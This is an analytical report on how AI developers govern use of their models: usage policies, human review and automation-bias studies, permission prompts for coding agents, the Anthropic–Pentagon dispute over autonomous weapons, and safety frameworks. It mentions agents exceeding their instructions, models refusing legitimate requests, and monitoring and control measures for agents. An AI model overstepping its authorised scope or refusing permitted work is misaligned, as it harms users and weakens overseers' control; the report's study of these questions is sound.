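Anthropic has responded to uncertainty by lowering the standard of proof. Rijo noticed that Anthropic used to act if it learned of a violation and now acts if it suspects one. Besides suspending customers, it can now also warn them or limit their use. The lower standard makes sense for a company that can rarely confirm a breach, but it makes customers who follow the rules more likely to lose a service they rely on. OpenAI lets customers appeal.

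None of this works for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that a model learned in training. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own computers, where the developer cannot monitor its use or cut off access. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers a family of open-weight health models and versions that others derive from them. To enforce it, Google would have to hear about a violation from someone else, and might then have to go to court. The policy may still influence a hospital with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but an anonymous user has little reason to follow it.

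### Do the rules mainly shift liability?

Baker Donelson wrote that OpenAI's 2025 revisions "essentially attempt to limit liability", and Yona also saw them as legal protection for the company. On this view, a developer sells a model it knows makes mistakes, forbids customers to rely on it without checking, and blames them when something goes wrong.

Parts of the policies look like attempts to avoid blame. Anthropic warns that its products "may not be suitable for all use cases" without identifying the unsuitable ones. If a lender uses Claude and refuses an applicant, she must be told that AI was involved but need not be told whose, so she may not know which developer to complain to. But Anthropic also requires robots to have independent speed limits, which may put off some customers, when a disclaimer would be easier if it only wanted to avoid blame.

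Developers can reply that customers know the setting better, and this is often true. A lender knows whether its applicants have irregular incomes, and it can compare the model's past recommendations with which borrowers repaid their loans. Oregon is an example of a well-prepared customer. For higher-risk uses, the state expects to ask its agencies for continuous monitoring, criteria for withdrawing a system, and a testing plan with pass marks. It also plans to publish a plain-language description of each approved system. OpenAI or Anthropic could not do most of this work from outside.

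Anthropic makes users responsible for the actions of the agents they deploy, including actions taken through tools and browsers. But if an agent ignores its instructions and gets into another company's systems, the customer's only mistake may have been to trust a product whose makers admit that it sometimes goes beyond what it was asked to do. The customer can restrict the agent's access, but only the developer can retrain the model, and the developer is the first to know when an update has changed its behaviour. It would be fairer to make customers responsible for what they can test and control, and developers responsible for faults in the model and for telling customers about them.

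Usage policies also bind only customers. A start-up that builds a symptom checker on an OpenAI model has to involve a licensed professional if the tool gives advice that requires a licence. When Ramaswamy and colleagues tested OpenAI's own ChatGPT Health, it gave triage advice without a clinician checking it. OpenAI could argue that its tool gives information, not licensed advice. A start-up could make the same argument, but OpenAI would decide whether to accept it.

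## Does human review make up for an unreliable model?

Usually only in part. OpenAI and Anthropic let customers use their models for many high-stakes decisions if a person reviews the output, a condition that protects people only if the reviewer catches the model's errors. To do that, a reviewer needs:

- time to examine each case
- enough competence to judge the answer
- information that doesn't come from the model
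- authority to overrule it
- errors that show up on inspection

Review can be useless if any one of these is missing. Even with plenty of time, a loan officer who sees only the model's summary won't notice that the model overlooked a payslip. Errors that are hard to check are especially troublesome, because people defer to a system more as checking gets harder, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

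### Doctors who received wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation and have recently run several experiments to test for it in doctors who use language models.

Training in the use of AI doesn't remove automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of them did. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations offered to a randomly chosen half of the doctors. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9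 per cent for the others.

If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 23 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of a model that cites its sources. Forty-six doctors in dermatology each answered 16 questions unaided. After each question, they saw the model's answer and citations, judged whether the citations supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

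Citations made wrong advice much more persuasive. When the doctor had been right and the model wrong, doctors kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. The numbers are small, and the questions with convincing citations may also have been harder. Still, a careful reviewer is supposed to check the sources, and doctors who checked them in these cases often gave up a right answer.

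Other studies found less harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong AI advice led participants to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 pathology assessments, or about 7 per cent. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that pathologists became less accurate after AI advice in only 32 of 5,264 observations. But that model was wrong only 120 times, so the pathologists had few wrong answers to accept. To judge reviewers, we need to know what share of the model's errors they catch.

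### When the model is more accurate than the reviewer

In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the model's answer was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The doctors ended up with the right answer in 31 of those, a catch rate of 34 per cent (calculated from the paper's counts, as it doesn't report one). However, they gave a wrong final answer in 67 cases where the model was right. The doctors, who had the final say, therefore made 128 errors, compared with 92 for the model alone.

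The researchers had asked the doctors to answer questions with the model's help, which is slightly different from checking its work. But a reviewer who can overrule a model can also overrule it wrongly, and this seems to be common. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

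The same three researchers had found this pattern in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, most of them with older kinds of AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) highlights how much their result depended on who was better at the task. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss in the 2024 analysis disappeared among studies from 2022 and 2023. The newer analysis has weaknesses too. Only 171 of its 1,955 results include a test of the AI alone, results varied widely between experiments, and AI agents did most of the work of finding and reading the papers.

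Human review helps most while the model is worse than the reviewer. Once the model is better, a reviewer may make the final decisions less accurate on average. An organisation could still have good reasons to keep a reviewer, who could consider facts the model never received or stop a rare catastrophic error that matters more than several small ones.

### A better model and a less attentive reviewer

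Reviewers may also pay less attention as a model improves. Suppose a model makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases and the reviewer catches 60 per cent of them, so 8 get through. The developer then releases a better model that makes only 5 errors in 1,000 cases. The reviewer now rarely sees a mistake, relaxes, and catches only 20 per cent, so 4 get through. The number of errors that get through has halved, although the model makes only a quarter as many. If the reviewer had stayed as alert as before, only 2 would have got through.

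The reviewer in this example also checks 1,000 cases and catches only one error. If she wrongly changes 2 of the 995 correct answers, the review adds more errors than it removes.

An AI system's wrong suggestions may mislead even experienced reviewers. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues describe an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. Every radiologist saw the 10 correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much those suggestions contributed to the drop.

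### Green's case against mandatory oversight

A rule that requires human review can do harm if it leads people to accept a system they would otherwise reject. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, a restriction an agency can avoid by having someone click "approve". Another 14 stressed that officials were free to disagree with the algorithm, and 7 required "meaningful" human involvement.

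Green argues that even the stricter rules require something people can't reliably do. Officials who are free to overrule an algorithm often do it badly. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased detention. Explaining an algorithm's answer can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. The task is also odd because an agency usually buys an algorithm to make better predictions than its staff, then asks the same staff to check those predictions.

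Green concludes that oversight rules give false security and shift blame. In his example, Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers who used it, though the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies mainly responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

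Anthropic's rule that the reviewer is responsible for the result could shift blame in the same way. The loan officer's employer decides how many cases she must review in a day, so holding her responsible for a rushed approval does little to change the conditions that caused the error.

Critics could reply that review can work if organisations design it well and measure it. Much of Green's evidence comes from older scoring tools, and doctors in the newer experiments did catch some of the models' errors. Green says it is an open empirical question how far better design could help, though he doubts it could fix the problem completely. He wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. So he and his critics agree that someone should test the review before the algorithm is used. OpenAI and Anthropic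 require a reviewer but don't say what share of errors the reviewer must catch.

### Designs that catch more errors

One promising design has reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's. Green cites experiments in which this improved people's use of algorithms. But it isn't enough by itself, because the doctors in the study by Chanda and colleagues also answered first and still abandoned correct answers. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion, though doctors and AI together did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Recording a first answer still lets a hospital count how often the model corrects its doctors and how often it misleads them.

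Reviewers also do better when something directs them to the doubtful cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious errors in three of the cases. A randomly chosen group also saw how accurate ChatGPT usually was and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation that combined the scores of three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the doctors who saw only the advice (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, the researchers had planted the errors, and other models may be worse at spotting errors they would make themselves.

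An organisation could go further and have people review only the doubtful cases. Suppose a warning system flags 100 of the 1,000 cases in the invented example, including 4 of the better model's 5 errors. The reviewer has ten times as long for each case and catches 3 of the 4, so 2 errors get through instead of 4. But if the system flags only 1 of the 5 errors, at least 4 get through, because nobody reviews the unflagged cases. This approach depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong, and Rabanser and colleagues found that agents often are not.

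Reviewers also need to learn from their mistakes. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 gave participants feedback on whether their answers were right. Combinations of people and AI tended to do better in those studies than in the others. Explanations from the AI were associated with worse results when participants got no feedback, and possibly with better results when they did. These findings are tentative because none of the studies varied feedback experimentally. Feedback is also hard to get in some jobs. For example, a lender finds out which approved borrowers failed to repay, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid.

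Another check is a sampled audit, in which experts examine a random sample of cases thoroughly instead of glancing at every one. This gives a fair estimate of the error rate, but the sample has to be large enough. When Vaccaro and colleagues had a second AI model audit the figures their agents had extracted from 30 papers, it found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. By the rule of three, up to about 10 per cent of papers could still contain such an error, even if the auditing model missed nothing. Audits also come too late for the person whose case went wrong, so they suit errors that an organisation can reverse.

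An organisation can measure how well reviewers catch errors by planting known errors in the material they check and counting how many they find. If they find 60 of 100, they probably catch between 50 and 70 per cent of real errors, provided the planted ones are similar.

### Why agents are harder to review

An agent may take hundreds of actions in a session, faster than a person can follow. Each command can look harmless even when the whole sequence is harmful. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) also warns that an agent can carry a wrong judgement into its later steps. If the agent has to ask before every action, users soon stop reading the requests, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue".

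Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of the company's programming agent's requests for permission. This alone is weak evidence that users review carelessly, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve those too. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who each got a request to approve one clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 13.6 per cent refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

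An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. By Anthropic's counts, the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6 per cent. People might pay more attention if they saw only the few requests that the check left unresolved, but the experiment did not test that.

Anthropic published these results to support its decision to let the automated check replace most approval requests, and it benefits commercially when its agent can work longer without interruption. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. They had no project of their own to protect, so real users might be more careful. However, 62 per cent of Claude Code users had at some point skipped permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, which suggests that many find the requests a nuisance.

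Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3 per cent of its requests for single actions. Some of those rejections were probably about taste rather than safety, but people evidently read the plans. Reviewing the plan and a few irreversible steps may therefore catch more problems than approving every command. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A plan can't cover everything an agent might try when it meets an obstacle, so Pan and colleagues also recommend specifying which actions need a person's confirmation and enforcing this with separate controls that the agent cannot waive.

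## Why did developers and the US military disagree over fully autonomous weapons?

If a model controls a fully autonomous weapon, nobody can catch its mistakes before they take effect. Anthropic would not let the Department of War use Claude for such weapons, and the department refused to accept that limit from a supplier. They disagreed more about who could write such a limit into a contract than about whether the models were ready.

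### From two exceptions to a blacklist

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the defence department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the history, most of which neither side disputes. Anthropic's usage policy was looser for military customers than its ordinary one. By January 2026 it allowed them to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

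In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Amodei refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario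 Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), where he pointed out that one threat treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

The next afternoon, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. OpenAI announced its own agreement that night. On 2 March, in the post where he said the technology "isn't ready" for many things, Altman announced an amendment about surveillance that left the weapons clause unchanged.

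The department formally designated Anthropic on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, an under secretary, called the company "hostile". The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

### Two courts, two results

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. The California case concerned a law about the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system. Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the designation under that law on 26 March and ruled against it on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and she found nothing in the record to suggest that the company would sabotage its own model.

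The case in Washington, D.C., concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. On 8 April, three appeal judges refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September, the judges upheld the designation by two votes to one.

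Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority required only a reasonable concern. The dissenting judge thought the law required a malicious supplier. The majority pointed out that Claude had turned down requests from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. Lin had given similar incidents much less weight. The agency in her account was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had helped to fix the problem. When an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation, Amodei told the department that the company had no objection.

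On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had still not decided two days later, and Morse (2026) thought it would probably grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

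Anthropic therefore entered December 2026 with one designation struck down and the other in force, which is why reports in October still mentioned a Pentagon blacklist after its win in August. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department was about to finish replacing Claude in classified work. Other parts of government remained open to the company. On 1 December, *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (unwire.hk, 2026) reported that approved public-sector security teams could use Claude Mythos 5.2 through Amazon's government cloud.

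Neither court had to decide whether Claude was reliable enough for weapons. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepted that the department could buy from another supplier, so the courts did not have to decide that either.

### Are frontier models too unreliable for weapons?

Amodei's argument about reliability has three premises:

1. A weapon that acts without a human decision must be extremely reliable.
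2. Today's frontier models are not that reliable.
3. A supplier that knows this should not provide its model for that use.

The first premise holds, since such a weapon could kill civilians or soldiers on its own side. Human soldiers do both, so a critic could say that a weapon only needs to make fewer mistakes than they do. But even a low error rate could produce many mistakes in a large enough force. In CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei imagined an army of 10 million drones. If each attacked one target and one attack in 10,000 was a mistake, 1,000 attacks would hit the wrong target.

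In support of the second premise, he told CBS News that AI models have a "basic unpredictability" that nobody has solved in a purely technical way. Independent evidence is consistent with this. Rabanser and colleagues found inconsistent results in all 15 models they tested, and adding a deadline changed GPT-5.2's behavior in Payne's simulated crises. However, neither study put a model in control of a weapon.

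Anthropic said that its view came from training and testing Claude. On 15 January Amodei emailed the department, explaining in detail the limits he proposed, which he based on the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". But the company doesn't seem to have published any test of Claude in a weapon, or a standard that a model would have to meet before the company dropped the exception. Outsiders have to infer from office tasks and war games how a model would behave on a battlefield. The inference is reasonable, because a battlefield adds jammed signals, poor images and an enemy trying to deceive the system, but measuring the model's behaviour directly would be much better.

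Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, supported Anthropic on social media in February 2026. He called its exceptions reasonable and said that large language models were not ready for national security settings, especially fully autonomous weapons. Shanahan had led Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage and that Google left in 2018 after staff protests. His support is more persuasive because he knew the military's needs and had reason to resent a technology company setting conditions. But he offered no data, so his statement adds only expert opinion to the second premise.

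### Narrow systems and language models

Neither Shanahan's point about language models nor Amodei's about "frontier AI systems" applies to every weapon that can act by itself. Warships have carried guns for decades that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor might react too slowly, and these guns don't need a language model. An official quoted in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) said that not all autonomous weapons would use AI, even in the future.

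A narrow system is easier to test than a general-purpose model. Its designers can list what it will detect, such as the speed and path of an object, and define a failure in advance. A general-purpose model accepts almost any input, so testers can cover only a small part of what it might receive. Narrow systems still make deadly mistakes. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British aircraft and an American one, killing three people. So the second premise is a reason to keep Claude out of weapons, but it doesn't show that every autonomous weapon is too unreliable or that narrow ones are safe.

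Systems that combine Claude with other software are harder to classify. Suppose Claude chooses which vehicles a group of drones should attack, and a small image-recognition program guides each drone to its target. If no person approves the targets, Claude has made the most important decision, even though it never fires a weapon. The contract would need to cover this case explicitly. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, and Just Security says people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous systems.

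### Should a supplier refuse?

The third premise is the most open to dispute, because a supplier could tell an expert customer about its product's weaknesses and let the customer decide. That is often fair when the customer bears the risk. But civilians near a target would also bear the risk, and they haven't agreed to it and don't have access to Anthropic's list of failure modes. This is a good reason for a company not to take part.

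Anthropic's refusal doesn't necessarily make anyone safer. If the department gave the job to a less reliable model from another company, more people might die. Refusing would reduce deaths only if it delayed the weapon, persuaded others to refuse too, or led to better tests.

Amodei told CBS News that Anthropic was "not categorically against" fully autonomous weapons, and he worried that the United States might need them if its adversaries had them. He had offered to help the department develop prototypes in a sandbox, a closed environment where failures do no harm. He said officials weren't interested unless they could do whatever they wanted from the start. Joint tests might have produced the standard his argument lacks. Anthropic could still propose one publicly, such as a maximum rate of attacks on the wrong target in trials where an opposing team tries to fool the weapon.

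### Objections that a better model would not remove

Amodei's second reason for the weapons exception was oversight. An army relies on soldiers to use common sense and sometimes to refuse an order. If one person commanded 10 million drones, nobody else would be able to refuse. He said there needed to be a conversation about "who is holding the button and who can say no".

More reliable drones would make this problem worse, because they would carry out an unlawful order as dependably as a lawful one. Only rules about command could solve it, such as requiring several people to authorise a large attack. But Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), published the day after Amodei's statement, gave unreliability as the only reason for the weapons exception. Someone who read only that statement would expect the exception to end once the models were reliable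 enough.

The surveillance exception rests mainly on rights. Anthropic called mass surveillance of Americans a violation of fundamental rights, and Amodei considered it an abuse of authority even where it is technically legal. In his emails to the department, he also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but he would still object if it collected exactly what its user wanted. He thought competition with other countries might justify autonomous weapons, but not mass surveillance of Americans.

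### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". His rhetoric reflects a serious argument about authority. Congress and the president, who answer to voters, determine together with the courts what the armed forces may do, whereas Anthropic's board is unelected. If every supplier added its own restrictions, a commander would have to know which actions each supplier allowed for its model, and a company could change its policy during a war.

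As an example of what worried him, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. If so, officers under missile attack might have had to wait for the company's approval. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But a ban that the supplier can lift by phone does give it power over military operations during an emergency. A fixed ban, or exceptions agreed in advance, would avoid this.

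Michael also feared that a supplier might disable or alter its model during an operation. The government later abandoned the claim that Anthropic could do this to a model it had already delivered. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down Claude on the department's systems, or see users' prompts.

A more plausible danger is that Claude refuses a task because of how Anthropic trained it. The appeal judges in Washington thought that this training could constrain military operations even without any later interference. A commander would consider a model unreliable if it refused a lawful order in combat. Amodei's fear that Claude would shoot the wrong person and the department's fear that it might not cooperate at all are both reasons not to give such a model sole control of a weapon.

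The department could also argue that it can judge without Anthropic whether a model works. Before the department approves a new version of Claude, it and its cloud suppliers run their own evaluations with realistic requests, without Anthropic's supervision. The delivered model doesn't change afterwards, so the results stay valid longer than for a commercial model that its developer keeps adjusting. The department also knows its missions better than Anthropic does and can test with classified data.

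In February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it did not want to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". He also said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. On this view, the ban Anthropic insisted on was unnecessary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could reply that a written ban would barely constrain the Pentagon if it had no such plans. He said that, as far as Anthropic knew, neither restriction had ever obstructed a user.

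The military's plans can also change. On 30 September Hegseth set up Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to a military command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the Army then ordered faster delivery of several autonomous systems, including "autonomous fires". These steps make it harder to treat Anthropic's concern as purely hypothetical, though they don't mean that a language model will choose targets.

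### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Autonomous weapons would still be regulated under an "all lawful uses" standard. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, sets the Department of Defense's policy on them. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment by deciding when and where to switch the weapon on, after which it may attack without a person approving each target. The directive does not prohibit any particular weapon, as Breaking Defense reported when the current version came out.

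Its testing rules are more demanding. Developers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or stop or ask an operator. Testers must check it again after its software changes. Most fully autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive this review in urgent cases. Human-supervised weapons used to defend a ship or base against sudden attack are generally exempt from the review.

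These rules partly address Amodei's argument, because a weapon run by Claude would have to pass tests that Claude might well fail. But the directive sets no maximum error rate, so officials decide case by case what is good enough. The directive is also department policy, not an act of Congress, so the department can rewrite it. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later, US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update could shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

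The order to update the directive is defensible, since rules from January 2023 predate most of the models in this dispute. But it weakens the department's claim that existing limits make a contract term unnecessary. A supplier that agrees to all lawful uses also accepts any future version of the policy, unless its contract refers to a fixed version.

### Helping to choose targets

Anthropic's exception covered only weapons that act with no human decision, so it allowed Claude to suggest a target if an officer made the final choice. Amodei called partially autonomous weapons "vital to the defense of democracy". Claude already supported operational planning and intelligence analysis. Fox News reported that the military had confirmed using advanced AI tools in the war with Iran and said humans made the final decisions.

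Trusting a model to suggest whom to kill but not to act on the suggestion makes sense if an officer can catch the model's mistakes. That depends on how much time, knowledge and independent information the officer has. A team that must approve 300 suggested targets in a 12-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each, which is hardly long enough to check whether a building is still a barracks.

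Reliability alone doesn't justify a sharp line at full autonomy, because Anthropic's exception would permit a hurried approval, which could leave nearly as many errors as no approval. Oversight is a better reason for the line, because an officer who approves a strike can be held responsible and can refuse to approve the next one. If Anthropic wanted its limit to reflect reliability, it would also need to set conditions on the review, as it does for civilian customers whose staff must "meaningfully review" loan decisions.

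### What could each contract prevent?

OpenAI's agreement lets the military use its models for "all lawful purposes". The wording OpenAI published bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department's 2023 directive allows some weapons to attack without a person approving each target, so this clause may not rule out their use. OpenAI said that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so a weaker directive would not loosen the restriction. However, this doesn't affect what the 2023 version already allows.

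In July 2026 OpenAI said that its contracts allow "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That statement has no condition about what law or policy requires, so unless the contract changed, it describes a broader limit than the contract clause sets.

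Besides the clause, OpenAI relies on supplying its models only through the cloud, on its own safeguards and on its staff with security clearances. Anthropic had less technical control over Claude on the department's systems. A monitor there recorded risk scores, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

| | Anthropic's terms before the dispute | OpenAI's agreement |
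|---|---|---|
| Limit on weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control |
| Controls beyond the contract | How Claude was trained | How the model was trained, live safeguards, cloud-only supply, cleared staff |
| Could prevent | Use by officials who follow the contract, and tasks Claude refuses | Use on board a weapon without a connection, and requests that the safeguards recognise |
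| Could not prevent | A breach that Anthropic never sees | A weapon that department policy allows, or a harmful request that looks routine |

Supplying a model only through the cloud makes it hard to use on a drone that has to work when the enemy jams its signal, but a model in a data centre could still send orders to drones that stay connected. A filter also couldn't easily detect whether a list of coordinates was going to an officer or straight to a weapon. In an internal memo quoted in the California case, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". That goes too far, because the safeguards could stop some uses that Anthropic's contract could only forbid. But OpenAI has published no test of how well they work in military use.

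The other large developers accepted similar terms. Elon Musk's xAI agreed to all lawful uses on classified systems in February 2026, apparently without exceptions. Google reportedly followed in April. Its contract reportedly states that its AI should not be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. If that account is right, Google could not enforce this expectation.

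The D.C. Circuit's ruling could make stronger controls risky for any supplier. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains that, on the majority's reading, a supplier can be a risk if it might limit functions the government considers necessary. OpenAI's live safeguards could limit such functions more directly than anything Anthropic had on the department's systems. The department agreed to those safeguards, so it has little reason to object now, but it could cite the ruling against OpenAI in a later dispute.

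## How do developers decide to hold back or restrict a new model?

A developer can also limit a use by withholding the model entirely. The largest developers make this decision under safety frameworks, documents that commit them in advance to precautions for models above a certain level of danger. In 2023 guidance, the UK government said that a company should set its risk thresholds beforehand, commit to particular safeguards at each one, and be prepared to pause development or deployment if those safeguards aren't ready. Deciding early helps because a company with a finished, valuable model has a strong incentive to conclude that the model is safe enough.

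### How OpenAI reaches a decision

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three areas in which a model could help cause severe harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Each area has a High threshold, for models that could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and a Critical threshold, for models that could open up new ones.

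Before a release, the company goes through roughly these steps:

1. Staff and outside experts test whether the model's dangerous capabilities may have reached a threshold.
2. Researchers test the model's alignment, for example whether it stays within its authorised scope.
3. Engineers build safeguards against misuse and unauthorised actions, and testers try to get past them.
4. The internal advisory group makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders accept or reject it.
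5. OpenAI releases the model, releases it with restrictions, or keeps it back.

The steps overlap, since a failed test may send engineers back to repair a safeguard.

OpenAI says it won't deploy a model that reaches its High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. At the Critical threshold, the same requirement applies during development, even if the company plans no release, so OpenAI may have to withhold a model from its own researchers. Its framework doesn't give a figure for how much remaining risk is acceptable.

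OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages, each with its own safeguards. During research, OpenAI mainly contains the model in closed environments. During internal deployment, when the company uses the model for its own practical work, it relies more on alignment tests and close monitoring. For external deployment, it adds protection against misuse by customers. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI acknowledged that demanding stronger evidence of alignment would slow its releases.

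OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* deals with legal duties such as those in the EU's AI Act. The Preparedness Framework can go beyond legal requirements.

### Anthropic's dropped promise and Google DeepMind's levels

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if a model's capabilities outpaced the company's safeguards. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The rewritten policy centers on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of Anthropic's models.

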